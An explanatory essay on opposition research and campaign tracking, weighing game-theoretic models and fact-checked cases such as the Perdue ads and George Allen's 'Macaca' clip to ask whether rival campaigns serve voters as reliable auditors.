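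Milgrom and Roberts themselves concluded that competition generally isn't enough for an unsophisticated judge, and can replace sophistication only in special cases, such as when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. A general election between two candidates fits that case well, since whatever loses one of them votes helps the other. A primary fits less well, because in a field of eight, for example, the candidate who pays to expose Marsh shares the benefit with six others, and each of them might prefer to let somebody else do it.

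### Why two partisans may search harder than one neutral investigator

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argued that when a judge can't see how hard anyone searches for evidence, two advocates with opposite aims can do better than a single investigator whose reward depends on the judge's decision.

Suppose a newspaper hires a freelance reporter to find out whether Marsh has been good for corn growers. There may be evidence that she helped them and evidence that she harmed them. The reporter has a 0.4 chance of finding each kind if she searches for it, and no chance otherwise. The newspaper can't watch her work, so it pays her only if her article changes readers' minds about Marsh, either way. Evidence on only one side will do this, but evidence on both sides cancels out. The reporter counts as an independent auditor because she earns the same whether Marsh comes out well or badly.

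If she searches only one side, her chance of payment is 0.40. If she searches both, she gets paid when exactly one search succeeds, which has a chance of 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. Searching both sides doubles her work but raises her chance of payment by only 0.08.

Suppose the newspaper instead hires two advocates, paying one if readers come to think better of Marsh and the other if they come to think worse of her. When both search, each gets paid if they find evidence for their side and the other finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. An advocate who doesn't search gets nothing, so searching is worth 0.24 to an advocate, three times what the extra search is worth to the reporter.

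This makes a large difference to what the newspaper, as judge, has to pay. Suppose each search costs the searcher $15,000. To make the reporter's extra search worthwhile, the newspaper has to offer her $15,000 ÷ 0.08 = $187,500 for a successful article. She succeeds 48% of the time, so it pays $90,000 on average for $30,000 worth of searching. An advocate will search for a prize of $15,000 ÷ 0.24 = $62,500, so the newspaper pays each advocate $15,000 on average, or $30,000 for two.

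The newspaper could instead pay the reporter for the documents she finds. *Partisan Advocates*, a later article in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the analysis to such contracts and concludes that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

The reporter's incentives get worse in one respect if she can search one side first and then decide whether to go on. She will search the other side only if she finds nothing on the first, because once she has a publishable article, searching further has a 40% chance of ruining it. So she will never hand in evidence on both sides, although searching both would turn up both kinds 16% of the time. Marsh's opponent, by contrast, will keep looking for damaging evidence even if Marsh's staff have found something favorable.

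An election should give advocates an even stronger incentive than these numbers suggest, because a candidate also gains by offsetting what the other side found. Both searches succeed with probability 0.16, and in those cases an advocate's find turns a defeat into a draw. Voters also don't have to fund the prize, because the prize is winning the election, and donors pay for the searches.

But the argument depends on the judge being unable to see how much work the researcher does. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition*, pointed out that a legislature able to observe an agency's research effort can reward it directly, for example by giving a diligent agency more freedom to choose its policy. Likewise, if the newspaper could watch the reporter go through both archives, it could pay her $15,000 for each. The argument also depends on both sides being able to afford a search. If only Marsh's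 opponent has money for research, voters hear from one motivated partisan and nobody answers him.

### What only an opponent can reveal

Polborn and Yi (2004), in *A rational choice model of informative positive and negative campaigning*, went further and argued that only an opponent can credibly tell voters certain things about a candidate. A candidate can easily prove that she went to law school, but not that she has never done anything disgraceful, because there are too many possibilities to rule out one by one.

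Their example is Wesley Clark, a retired general who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2004. Clark's website displayed his military records and quotations from people who admired him. This didn't tell voters much, since any four-star general must have admirers. Voters needed to know how many people thought badly of him and whether they had good reasons, and his competitors were much more likely to find out. An old quotation in which he praised Bush's national security team surfaced during the campaign.

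In Polborn and Yi's model, each candidate has two qualities. One, *w*, covers things that candidates can demonstrate for themselves, such as their experience and platform. The other, *v*, covers their integrity and other matters that only the opponent can reveal. A voter chooses candidate 1 over candidate 2 if

E(v₁ + w₁) + z ≥ E(v₂ + w₂),

where E means the voter's best estimate and *z* is a random shock before election day. The candidates know all four values, but each can send voters only one message, because voters have limited attention. A candidate therefore has to choose between advertising their own *w* and exposing the opponent's *v*.

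If all values are equally likely, a candidate attacks when the opponent's integrity is further below the maximum score than the candidate's own merit is above the minimum. For example, if both scores run from 0 to 10 and Marsh's integrity is 3, it is 7 points below the maximum. Her opponent's merit is 6, which is 6 points above the minimum, so he attacks her.

Voters then learn that Marsh scores 3 on integrity. They also work out that his opponent's merit is between 0 and 7, since he would have advertised it if it were higher, and they guess 3.5. On these two qualities, Marsh's opponent leads by 0.5. If he had advertised his merit instead, voters would have known that he scores 6. But they would also have worked out that Marsh's integrity is above 4, since otherwise his opponent would have attacked. They would have guessed 7, leaving Marsh's opponent behind by 1.

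So the attack was his best choice, although it lowered his own standing from 5 to 3.5. Polborn and Yi cite a review of earlier research in which 19 studies found that people liked the attacker less after a negative ad and only 3 found that they liked the attacker more. Candidates may still run negative ads because a positive ad would do them even less good.

Under the model, voters can also take some comfort when an opponent doesn't attack, because he would have used anything terrible he knew about Marsh. This only works if he has looked. The model also predicts that attacks will concentrate on the candidates voters know least about. With both scores running from 0 to 10, the chance of an attack is one half. If voters already know Marsh's integrity to within a range of 4 points, the chance falls to 4 ÷ (2 × 10), or one fifth.

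Polborn and Yi conclude that voters are better off when candidates may campaign negatively. In their model, an attack is usually bad news about both candidates, so voters have reason to be disappointed when they see one, but banning attacks would not make the candidates any better.

Voters in Polborn and Yi's model still don't learn everything, because each candidate can send only one message. The two messages reveal two of the four values directly, and voters have to guess the rest. When Polborn and Yi let candidates report everything voters didn't know, voters learned all of it, by much the same reasoning as in Marsh's farm record. Real campaigns can send more than one message, but they can tell voters much less than a research book contains, so some of what rivals find will never reach most voters.

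The model also assumes that every message is true, which Polborn and Yi admit may not seem very realistic. They argue that an outright lie badly hurts its sponsor if someone exposes it, and that even a distorted ad can prompt newspapers to look into the subject themselves.

### What attack ads contain

The theory would be of little use if real attacks were mostly insults. Geer tested this in *In Defense of Negativity* (2006) by analysing presidential candidates' television ads from 1960 to 2004. He counted any criticism of one candidate by another as negative, according to Vanderbilt University's *Negative ads play crucial role in political campaigns, says Vanderbilt professor* (2006). This definition covers both fair and unfair criticism.

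Some researchers classify a whole ad as positive or negative, but Geer classified each appeal within it (Allen and Stevens 2021). Suppose an ad by Marsh's opponent says that she voted to raise the fuel tax, that he will cut it, and that his family has farmed for four generations. This ad contains one negative appeal and two positive ones. Classifying them separately lets a researcher ask which of the three comes with any evidence.

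Geer compared negative and positive appeals on four tests: whether they concern issues, are specific, come with documentation, and raise issues that matter to the public. Negative appeals did better on all four. He explains that an attack needs evidence to work. A candidate can say he wants a strong economy without elaborating, but to say his opponent would wreck it, he has to point to a policy and explain what it would do. Geer argued that in 2008 Barack Obama couldn't have called John McCain unprepared to command the armed forces, because McCain's record would have made the claim look silly.

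His examples include both kinds of inconsistency that trackers look for. *John Geer's Attack Ad Hall of Fame* describes a Democratic ad from 1952, the year television attack ads began, that accused Republicans of audience-dependent contradiction, or telling different groups different things. A 2004 Bush campaign ad accused Kerry of repositioning by showing him windsurfing and setting out the opposite positions he had taken on the same issues. Geer's other example of an informative attack is a 1964 ad that gave seven pieces of evidence that Barry Goldwater wanted to change Social Security.

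Attack ads have also become more common without becoming more personal. Geer (2010) reported in *Fanning the Flames* that attacks made up about 20% of the content of presidential candidates' television ads in the 1970s, around 40% by the 1990s and over 60% in 2008. His earlier research found that personal attacks stayed flat over 40 years and that policy disagreements drove most of the increase.

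This is good evidence that attackers bring more documentation than candidates who praise themselves, though that is a fairly low standard. It is weaker evidence that their claims are fair, because an ad can document a vote and still mislead people. *In politics negativity can be positive* (Geer and Goldstein, 2008) concedes that many negative ads "unfairly, even scurrilously" isolate candidates' votes or statements. Even Geer's favourite attack ad, which shows Dukakis riding in a tank in 1988, fabricates a small detail by using the sound of an 18-wheel truck's grinding gears.

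Geer also described his collection as ads that the candidates aired, but the most notorious attack of 2004 came from an outside group, Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which disputed Kerry's war record. An interviewer at WNYC Studios told Geer that the group's ads were "pretty much made up", and he replied that the real problem was how much attention the news media gave them. He may be right about the media. But outside groups now do a large share of the tracking and research, and a group that few voters have heard of may take less care over an ad than a candidate who has to answer for it.

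### Why anyone would believe a rival

One objection is that voters will discount anything the opponent says about Marsh because they know he wants her to lose. They do seem to hold attacks against the attacker. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* concludes from studies since 2007 that attacks reduce positive feelings toward the attacker more than toward the target.

People who work in tracking reply that voters don't have to believe the rival, because they can watch the footage. Rodell Mollineau brought this lesson to American Bridge from Harry Reid's 2010 campaign in Nevada. The New Republic reported that some of Reid's online ads contained only recordings of his opponent, Sharron Angle. Reid won by five points. One race can't show that the recordings won it for him, but the approach fits Mattes and Redlawsk's finding that an ad's content and believability explain voters'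 responses better than its negativity does.

Voters' distrust may even make rivals better auditors. Stephenson gives the example of a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty. She will look harder for evidence if she must prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt than if she only has to show that guilt is more likely than not. Similarly, if voters would believe any accusation, a campaign could make one up instead of paying for a tracker.

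Distrust can also push a rival to gather better evidence. In another of Stephenson's examples, an agency can study either a regulation's cost to the economy or its benefit to the environment. The economic study takes 4 units of effort and improves the decision by 5, while the environmental study takes 12 and improves it by 12.5. The agency prefers the economic study, which leaves it 1 unit better off instead of 0.5. The legislature much prefers the environmental study because it doesn't have to do the work, and it can get that study by forbidding the agency to consider costs. Voters can put similar pressure on a campaign. Spreading rumours takes almost no effort, while getting recordings requires someone to follow Marsh around for months, so voters who ignore unsourced rumours but listen to recordings give the campaign a reason to do the extra work.

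This only works up to a point. Stephenson warns that if the standard of proof gets too high, the investigator will stop trying. Voters who dismissed every recording from the other party as a trick would give that party no reason to make any.

How far to trust footage depends first on what the rival claims it shows. A recording of Marsh telling corn growers that she will keep the ethanol subsidy is good evidence that she said so, whoever held the camera, but not that the ethanol industry paid her to say it. If the rival claims that she never mentioned any conditions, a clip isn't enough, and somebody has to watch the entire speech. People most often overstate the argument from raw footage when it comes to claims about what a candidate left out, because groups usually circulate clips and choose which ones to release.

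Forgery also has to be difficult, or at least likely to be discovered. That is a reasonable assumption at a public rally, where there are other cameras and hundreds of witnesses, and Marsh's own staff can publish their recording if the tracker has altered his. At a private dinner there may be only one recording. As convincing fake audio gets easier to make, voters have more reason to doubt a single recording, and Marsh has a better chance of getting away with calling a real one fake. A second recording from a different phone would help a great deal.

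If the opponent has a recording of Marsh's ethanol promise to the growers but only a donor's word that she contradicted it at the dinner, voters can check the promise themselves but have to trust the opponent about what she said at the dinner.

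## The case against rivals as auditors

A rival searches a candidate's record for anything that could lose her votes. That includes damaging inconsistencies, but also damaging remarks that reveal no inconsistency. The rival has little reason to look for contradictory promises that wouldn't change how people vote.

Suppose Marsh has made opposite promises to a hospital association and a group of insurers about a billing rule that few voters have heard of. An opponent who has both recordings may never use them, because an ad would have to explain the rule first. He would use her remark that the host town of the county fair is a dump, though it tells voters little about how she would govern. He would also call her change on the fuel tax a flip-flop, even if she had honestly reconsidered. Someone who only wanted to know whether Marsh is consistent would start with the billing rule and ignore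 her remark about the town.

In theory, opposed advocates correct for this bias because each side supplies what the other leaves out. Critics of tracking point to clips taken out of context, findings that groups hold back for effect, subjects that neither side wants to raise, and harm to the people being watched. Having an opposing side helps with some of these problems more than others.

### Clips and votes without their context

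In December 2020 American Bridge ran a television ad in Georgia in which a former Marine drill instructor accused Senator David Perdue of "voting for pay raises for himself while he votes against military pay raises". The votes were real, but *Cherry-Picked Pay-Raise Attacks on Perdue*, from the nonprofit FactCheck.org, explains what they were for. Members of Congress get an automatic cost-of-living rise unless they pass a law to stop it, and since 2009 they have stopped it by putting a pay freeze into much larger bills. Perdue voted against two of those bills. One, in March 2018, was a $1.3 trillion spending bill that also funded a 2.4% military pay rise, so American Bridge could count his vote against it both as a vote for his own raise and as a vote against the military's.

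The ad left out the reasons Perdue gave at the time. He had said that the 2018 bill cost too much and that a few politicians had written it behind closed doors, and that the December 2016 bill funded the government for only part of the year. The ad also left out his votes for other bills that froze congressional pay, and for the bills behind a 3.1% military pay rise in 2020. A senator's press release doesn't prove his motives, so FactCheck.org was partly taking Perdue's word. But whatever his motives were, a vote on a $1.3 trillion spending bill doesn't show what a senator thinks of one section of it.

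Zach Hudson, a spokesman for American Bridge, replied that "nothing in that statement is untrue" and that it didn't matter what else Perdue had voted on. But anyone checking Perdue's consistency would need to know about his other votes.

Earlier that year, American Bridge had similarly defended an ad accusing Donald Trump of shipping 17 tons of "our masks and supplies" to China, saying the ad stated the facts of the shipment. According to FactCheck.org's *FactChecking Ad About Donating ‘Our Masks and Supplies’ to China*, American companies, charities and a church had donated the supplies for Chinese health workers, and the State Department carried them on planes it was already sending to bring Americans home. On the day the supplies arrived, China had more than 20,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19 and the United States had 11.

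Republicans do this too, sometimes to each other. An ad in the 2026 Republican Senate runoff in Texas attacked Senator John Cornyn for supporting "Muslim mass immigration". Spencer (2026), in the FactCheck.org analysis *Ad in Texas GOP Runoff Attacks Cornyn on Immigration, Islam*, found that the ad took his 2021 remark about immigration out of context. Ken Paxton won the runoff, and a day later he posted an ad in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, said the southern border should have "a giant welcome mat out front". Talarico had said this in a debate that January, and the Dallas Observer printed the rest of his sentence: "and a lock on the door". Leaving out those words made it sound as if he wanted an open border rather than a controlled one. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated Paxton's claim Mostly False in *Did James Talarico say US border should have ‘a giant welcome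 mat’?* (Tuquero, 2026).

The NRSC, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee, made an even shorter cut. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, had described himself as dangerous to big businesses that he said were hurting the public, and to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. The committee's ad used only the one second in which he called himself "dangerous". CNN pointed out that the committee had earlier posted a fairer four-second clip, in which he said, "If you're Chuck Schumer, I'm pretty damn dangerous." The committee therefore had the context and removed it, but its spokesperson replied that El-Sayed "did in fact say he was dangerous", which is much the same defence as Hudson's.

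Accurate evidence can mislead voters because they know less than the researchers about the rest of the file. In *Misinformation*, Li and Li (2013) use the title word to mean this gap in knowledge rather than lies. In their model, a candidate campaigns about either himself or his rival, and pays for evidence that is right with a probability *k* of at least one half. He can pay for more accurate evidence, but he can't choose what it shows.

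Suppose Marsh's opponent has read her whole file and thinks there is an 80% chance that she is qualified, while voters think the chance is 50%. A piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time comes out against her. Voters now put her chance of being qualified at

0.5 × 0.2 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%.

If they had started from her opponent's 80%, they would have reached

0.8 × 0.2 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 50%.

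The evidence is the same in both cases, but voters who don't know what else is in the file take it much too hard.

Li and Li find that attacks can help voters identify the stronger candidate. In their equilibrium, that candidate pays for a campaign so informative that a weaker one would lose by copying it. Attacking is sometimes the best way to run such a campaign, so a ban on attacks can hurt a strong candidate and never helps one. Competition between the candidates also makes it easier for the stronger one to stand out. But these results assume that candidates can't bias the evidence, and a committee biases it when it trims four seconds to one.

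Defenders of tracking reply that the other side can show the rest of the tape. This is a good reply when the tape is public and the missing part is short, as with Talarico's lock on the door. It is weaker in Perdue's case, because American Bridge had shown its ad more than 1,200 times within weeks. To answer it, he would have had to pay to reach the same viewers and then explain how Congress freezes its own pay. The threat of correction doesn't seem to deter these groups much either, since both American Bridge and the NRSC stood by their ads when fact-checkers asked about them. And a candidate can't show the rest of a tape that only the rival has.

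The advice to watch the footage has also become less useful, because AI can now fake footage. In March 2026 the NRSC released a nearly 90-second ad in which an AI-generated Talarico reads out his real old social media posts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate GOP uses James Talarico’s words against him with deepfake attack ad* (2026).

### Findings held back for effect

Rivals also choose when to publish. If Marsh's opponent gets both ethanol recordings on 9 October and keeps them until the last weekend before the election, the growers and donors will go on relying on Marsh's promises for three weeks, and anyone who votes early will do so without knowing about the recordings.

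*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models the timing of a scandal's publication as a trade-off between credibility and scrutiny. An opposition group receives scandalous material at a random time and knows whether the scandal is real, but voters don't. Once the group publishes, people start to examine the story. Publishing early suggests that the group has nothing to hide, but gives people longer to find out if the scandal is fake.

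In one version of the model, people debunk fake scandals at a constant rate λ, and real ones never collapse. If voters think a new accusation has probability *m* of being real, and it survives until election day, their belief rises to

m ÷ (m + (1 − m)e^(−λt)),

where *t* is the time between publication and the election.

Suppose λ is 0.1 per week and voters give an accusation a 50% chance of being true when it first appears, however close the election is. A fake published ten weeks before the election has a 37% chance of reaching election day without being debunked, and one published a week before has a 90% chance. Voters will be 73% confident in an accusation that has survived ten weeks, but only 53% confident in one that has survived a single week. A group with a real scandal should therefore publish early, so that voters are 73% confident by election day. A group with a fake should wait,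 because voters' confidence drops to zero if somebody debunks the story. Their average confidence on election day will be 0.37 × 73% = 27% if the group publishes early, and 0.90 × 53%, or about 48%, if it waits.

In the equilibrium that Gratton and colleagues focus on, groups release real scandals as soon as they find them, and release fakes later or not at all. Voters who understand this trust early accusations more and late ones less, to the point where a group with a fake no longer gains by waiting.

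They tested this on scandals in the first terms of the five presidents who ran for re-election between 1977 and 2008. They dated each scandal by its first mention in The Washington Post and checked whether later evidence confirmed it. Most fake scandals appeared in the last quarter before the election, while the real ones were scattered across the term. UNSW's *Vital Signs* (2020), a column by Holden, gives two examples of late fakes: "Billygate", the claim in October 1980 that Jimmy Carter's brother was a Libyan agent of influence, and "Filegate", the claim in 1996 that Bill Clinton's White House had improperly obtained FBI files on its opponents.

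This evidence is thin because it covers only 15 scandals. The test for whether fakes came later gave a p-value of 0.114, above the usual threshold of 0.05. For the last 60 weeks of each term the p-value was 0.003, but that result rests on ten scandals, which the economists themselves had sorted into real and fake.

The model also leaves out an ordinary reason for delay, which is that voters forget. A tracking group may save a perfectly genuine clip because nobody will remember it in November if it comes out in March. And a late accusation can be true. The recording of Donald Trump talking crudely about women appeared a month before the 2016 election and 11 years after it was made, and it was real. (The Washington Post says it obtained the unedited video only hours before publishing.)

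The model may still explain how groups treat misleading clips. Like a fake, a genuine clip taken out of context becomes less convincing under scrutiny, so the group that cut it has a reason to release it too late for anyone to find the rest of the speech.

Defenders can answer that voters are free to discount late accusations, and that a group with solid material has good reason to publish early. In his column, Holden made this argument about The New York Times' report on Trump's taxes. He thought its publication five weeks before the 2020 election was a reason to trust it, because that left time for scrutiny. But voters can't see how long a group held its material before publishing. The date on a recording helps a little, since someone who first sees an August clip in late October can ask why it wasn't released sooner. Even then, people who voted before its release can't change their votes.

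### Subjects that neither side raises

A rival may decide never to publish a scandal. Hidir and Zhao (2023), in *When to Go Negative in Political Campaigns?*, modelled an incumbent who can release a scandal about a challenger's honesty and has private information about her ability. Voters will also learn something about her ability before the election. The incumbent doesn't know whether the scandal will convince voters or backfire.

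Suppose Marsh is challenging a sitting senator and is equally likely to be able or weak. The senator and the voters each receive information about her ability that is right 80% of the time. If he has heard that she is able, the chance that voters will hear the opposite, and that he will win without a scandal, is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If he has heard that she is weak, his chance is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. Releasing a scandal with a 60% chance of convincing voters therefore helps him if he thinks Marsh is able, but not if he thinks she is weak. In the second case, he keeps quiet about her dishonesty because he already expects to beat her.

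Now suppose the voters' information is right only 60% of the time. Without the scandal, the senator would beat a weak Marsh with probability 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 56%, so he would release it regardless of what he had heard about her. Voters who know more about ability can therefore hear less about corruption, and Hidir and Zhao show that this can leave them worse off. The result holds only if voters care enough about corruption for the scandal to decide their vote.

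In that model only one side has anything to hide. If both do, both may stay silent. Suppose the senator has also promised the growers and the donors opposite things about ethanol, and each campaign has recordings of the other candidate. If either publishes, the other will too. Each candidate then loses three points, the margin stays the same, and both have paid for the ads. Neither has a reason to publish first, so voters never hear about either contradiction.

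Two candidates who care only about beating each other can't both benefit from silence, because what helps one must hurt the other. If both prefer it, they must have another reason, which might be the cost of the ads, a third candidate who would pick up the votes they lose, or a donor who supports them both. It is hard to say how often this happens, because when both sides stay silent, there is no ad for a fact-checker to examine.

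Primary rivals, third-party candidates and reporters also have reasons to speak, but third-party candidates seldom have money for research, and primary rivals often endorse the winner. Most outside groups support one of the two candidates, so they make the same calculation about whether to speak. Tracking groups concentrate on close races, so a candidate in a safe seat may have no opponent who can afford to check her.

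Competition can waste information even when nobody is hiding a scandal. *Information Revelation in Constant-Sum Games* (Kartik, Squintani and Tinn, 2012, revised August 2026) models two candidates who care only about winning, which makes the election a constant-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each candidate has private information about which policy would work best and reveals it only through the policy they propose. Under fairly general conditions, voters are no better off than if they had elected the same candidate whatever the two proposed, so they benefit at most from what the better-informed candidate knows.

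Suppose voters initially think the ethanol subsidy should stay as it is. Marsh's experts recommend raising it by 6 cents a gallon, and her opponent's recommend 3. Each recommendation deserves as much weight as the voters' initial view. If both candidates honestly averaged their own experts' figure with the voters' zero, Marsh would propose an increase of 3 cents and her opponent would propose 1.5. Voters could work back from these proposals to the experts' figures and average all three numbers: (0 + 6 + 3) ÷ 3 = 3. This matches Marsh's proposal, so they would elect her and get the best policy.

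But voters would also reward the bolder candidate, because two expert reports that point the same way justify a larger change than either report alone. Both candidates therefore have a reason to exaggerate. In the equilibrium that Kartik and colleagues describe, they exaggerate until a bolder proposal no longer wins more votes. In this example, Marsh proposes 4 cents and her opponent proposes 2. Voters can still work out that the best figure is 3, but neither candidate offers it, and both proposals miss it by the same amount, so voters have no reason to prefer either one.

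This result shows that opposed interests aren't enough to make two candidates tell voters everything they know. It concerns expertise that candidates reveal through their promises, while Milgrom and Roberts wrote about evidence that people can publish and others can check. So it doesn't refute the case for rivals as auditors, but it does show how much that case depends on checkable evidence.

### Harm to the people watched

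Opposition researchers also investigate people who, unlike candidates, haven't chosen public life. In 2017, when Scott Pruitt ran the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a lawyer working for America Rising filed records requests for several agency employees' emails that mentioned Pruitt or President Trump, and for their correspondence with Democrats in Congress that might have criticised the agency. Each request came within days of the employee voicing concern about the agency's direction or criticising Pruitt in public. The EPA had already signed a $120,000 contract for "media monitoring" with Definers Public Affairs, an affiliate of America Rising that Joe Pounder had also founded. The requests left employees worried about their freedom to speak.

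America Rising's nonprofit arm, America Rising Squared, also sent trackers to film the environmental campaigners Bill McKibben and Tom Steyer, neither of whom was then running for office. Its executive director, Brian Rogers, said it had chosen them because they "aggressively target conservative thought leaders". Steyer called it "classic propaganda from an authoritarian regime".

The most serious disclosure involved the personnel file of Abigail Spanberger, a Democratic candidate for Congress in 2018 who had been a postal inspector before she joined the CIA. That July, America Rising made a routine request to the National Archives for her employment dates, salaries, job title and position description. The Archives passed the request to the Postal Service, which sent back her entire file, unredacted. It included her SF-86, a form that asks applicants for sensitive government jobs for a great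 deal of private information. America Rising gave the file to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican House candidates.

The Postal Service's inspector general reported in December 2018 that an administrative assistant in human resources had mishandled the request and that the release had broken federal law and the service's policy. The report cleared America Rising of wrongdoing because the group had asked through the proper channels. That seems fair for the request itself, since America Rising had asked for much less than it received. Passing on the form is harder to defend. A researcher with no stake in the election would have had little reason to send it to a super PAC, but America Rising's business was supplying material to Republican groups.

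Defenders would say that filming people in public is legal, that anyone may request government records, and that reporters use the same methods. Steyer and McKibben were influential people trying to change policy, so it was reasonable to scrutinize their public statements. This defense is much less convincing for the EPA's staff, who hadn't asked anyone to vote for them and attracted attention by disagreeing with their boss. The usual remedy for a misleading clip is a correction from the other side, but while the Democrats could answer an unfair ad about Spanberger, they couldn't make her form private again.

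Voters may also suffer if the prospect of a well-informed opponent changes how an officeholder governs. In *Electoral Competition, Control and Learning*, Dewan and Hortala-Vallve (2017) studied an incumbent who can attempt a risky reform or play safe. A reform shows voters how able the incumbent is, but it can go wrong and leave them worse off. The incumbent may therefore attempt too little reform for fear of failure, or too much in the hope of getting lucky. Dewan and Hortala-Vallve found that both problems get worse when an opponent's campaign can reveal information.

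In a simplified example, suppose Marsh has won her seat and is up for re-election. Voters think there is a 60% chance that she is competent and a 50% chance that her challenger is. Marsh doesn't know whether she is competent either, but a farm reform would show it, because it will succeed if she is and fail if she isn't. If the challenger's campaign tells voters nothing, she can win by doing nothing. But suppose the campaign will move voters' estimate of the challenger to either 70% or 30%, with equal probability. Doing nothing then gives Marsh only a 50% chance of keeping her seat, while the reform gives her 60%, so she tries it. If a failure would ruin more farms than a success would help, voters may suffer serious harm in finding out whether she is competent.

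The campaign in this model reveals the challenger's ability rather than the incumbent's past, so the model doesn't directly describe tracking. If a rival could use a recording to turn a failed reform into an attack ad, Marsh might well become more cautious instead. Dewan and Hortala-Vallve also don't claim that such campaigns always do harm. Voters can lose overall when they learn little about the challenger from the campaign but it still changes what the incumbent does.

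## What tracking has caught, and whether voters cared

Trackers have recorded many candidates saying things that hurt them, but the famous recordings seldom show a candidate contradicting herself. Some show gaffes. Others show a candidate telling a friendly crowd what he really thinks. These belong in a separate category because the candidate neither contradicts himself nor regards the remark as a mistake. Such remarks do harm only when a rival plays them to people who disagree.

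Rodell Mollineau of American Bridge told The New Republic in 2012 that the Tea Party, the conservative movement then shaping Republican primaries, had moved far from the general public. He was therefore counting on footage of candidates saying what they meant, which was almost as useful to him as footage of a blunder.

### Sorting the famous cases

| Candidate | What the recording shows | Who made it | Closest category |
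|---|---|---|---|
| George Allen, 2006 | Calls a tracker "Macaca" | A tracker for his opponent, Jim Webb | Gaffe |
| Sue Lowden, 2010 | Suggests that people "barter" for health care | A tracker for Harry Reid | Gaffe, or a sincere view |
| Sharron Angle, 2010 | Gives her opinions on conservative radio and at campaign events | Broadcasters and people filming the events | Sincere view |
| Michele Bachmann, 2011 | Says everybody should pay some tax, "even if it's a dollar" | An American Bridge tracker | Sincere view |
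| Rick Perry, 2011 | Complains that nearly half of Americans pay no income tax | An American Bridge tracker | Sincere view |
| Bruce Braley, 2014 | Belittles a senator as a farmer with no law degree | Somebody at a private fundraiser | Sincere view |

Bachmann made her remark at a town hall meeting in South Carolina, and Perry made his to conservative activists in Iowa a few weeks later. The Wall Street Journal reporter who put the two together described their position as the "new Republican orthodoxy". Neither clip shows a candidate telling one audience the opposite of what they told another. The tension is within the party's platform, because a party that campaigns for lower taxes may have trouble explaining why low earners should pay more.

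Braley comes closest to doing that. He was a Democratic congressman running for the Senate in Iowa. In January 2014 he warned lawyers at a Texas fundraiser that if Republicans won the Senate, the Judiciary Committee might go to Chuck Grassley, "a farmer from Iowa who never went to law school". America Rising published the video that March. Braley apologised, and he lost in November.

The video shows him choosing to share a view with lawyers that he would hardly have shared at an Iowa farm show. To establish that he contradicted himself to suit his audience, we would also need a recording from the same months in which he told Iowans that a farmer was the right person to run the committee.

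Misleading clips in ads from the 2026 midterms made remarks by James Talarico and Abdul El-Sayed look worse by cutting them short, but neither man had contradicted himself.

Repositioning is missing from the table too, probably because the evidence for it usually comes from old votes. Mary Anne Carter, who worked on Rick Scott's 2010 campaign for governor of Florida, gave an example in Campaigns & Elections' *Oppo 2010*, a discussion among four veteran researchers. Scott's primary opponent had left Congress ten years earlier, and votes that had seemed fine at the time now stood out. Her team needed only the voting record to find them, not a tracker.

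So none of the six clearly shows a candidate telling different audiences contradictory things. But the sample is small and wasn't drawn at random. Even if one in five of all finds were such a contradiction, a random six would include none about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

The sample isn't random either, because these cases are famous, and gaffes are much more likely than contradictions to become famous. Viewers can understand "Macaca" from one short clip, but to understand Ellen Marsh's ethanol promises they have to watch two clips and notice the dates. Suppose trackers find 100 gaffes and 50 audience-dependent contradictions, and one gaffe in 10 becomes famous but only one contradiction in 50. Then the famous cases will be ten gaffes and one contradiction, although a third of what the trackers found was contradictions. A fairer count would start from a tracking group's whole archive.

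We therefore can't conclude from the famous cases that trackers rarely find contradictions. But the cases suggest that trackers rarely become known for finding them, which affects what a group will spend money looking for.

### George Allen in Virginia

In the summer of 2006, George Allen, a Republican senator from Virginia, was running for re-election and preparing to run for president. He had spent much of the season in Iowa and New Hampshire, which vote early in presidential primaries. He had $7 million and led his opponent, Jim Webb, by about ten points. Webb was a former Republican who had been Ronald Reagan's navy secretary and later turned against the Iraq War.

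Webb's campaign sent S. R. Sidarth, a 20-year-old Indian-American student at the University of Virginia, to film Allen's events. On 11 August, after five days of filming, Allen pointed him out to the crowd during a speech in a state park near the Kentucky border. He called Sidarth "Macaca, or whatever his name is", and welcomed him to "America and the real world of Virginia".

The word "macaca" was obscure enough that television pundits argued over what it meant. The New Republic traced it to "macaque", which Belgian colonialists had used for Africans. Karpf (2010) writes in *Macaca Moments Reconsidered* that Allen was trying to say that Webb was out of the state raising money instead of meeting "real Virginians".

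Webb's staff weren't sure what to do with the video. At first they concentrated on the phrase "real world of Virginia", which they thought would annoy Democrats in the affluent suburbs of northern Virginia, and didn't use the slur. They kept the video for three days while they persuaded The Washington Post to write about it, then put it on YouTube on 14 August. The Post ran the story on its front page the next day.

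The gap in the polls narrowed to about five points. Allen then made things worse by accusing a debate questioner of "casting aspersions" for asking about his mother's Jewish upbringing. He also faced allegations, which he denied, that he had often used a racist slur in his youth. Webb won 49.6% to 49.2%, by about 9,000 votes, ending Allen's presidential hopes.

Sidarth's video supported an accusation that Allen's critics were already making, though it didn't contradict anything he had said before. That spring Ryan Lizza had reported in The New Republic that Allen once kept a noose in his law office, collected Confederate flags, and had voted against a holiday for Martin Luther King Jr. Webb had responded mildly to that article, and the polls had not moved much. Voters could watch the video and judge it for themselves.

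### Karpf's case against the clip

David Karpf, a political scientist, thinks the popular version of this story, in which an ordinary citizen brought down a senator by posting a video on YouTube, is mostly wrong. Sidarth was working for the campaign, and the Post had already agreed to run the story when the video went online. The clip received more than 380,000 views, but most of the viewers probably didn't live in Virginia, and those who lived elsewhere and only watched the video had no effect on the election.

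Karpf argues that the clip mattered because organised activists used it. He studied Daily Kos, then the largest progressive community blog in the United States, where any member could post. He read all 825 posts filed under the candidates' names or the race between December 2005 and the day before the election. Posts rose from 14 in early August to 164 in the second half of the month, after the video came out.

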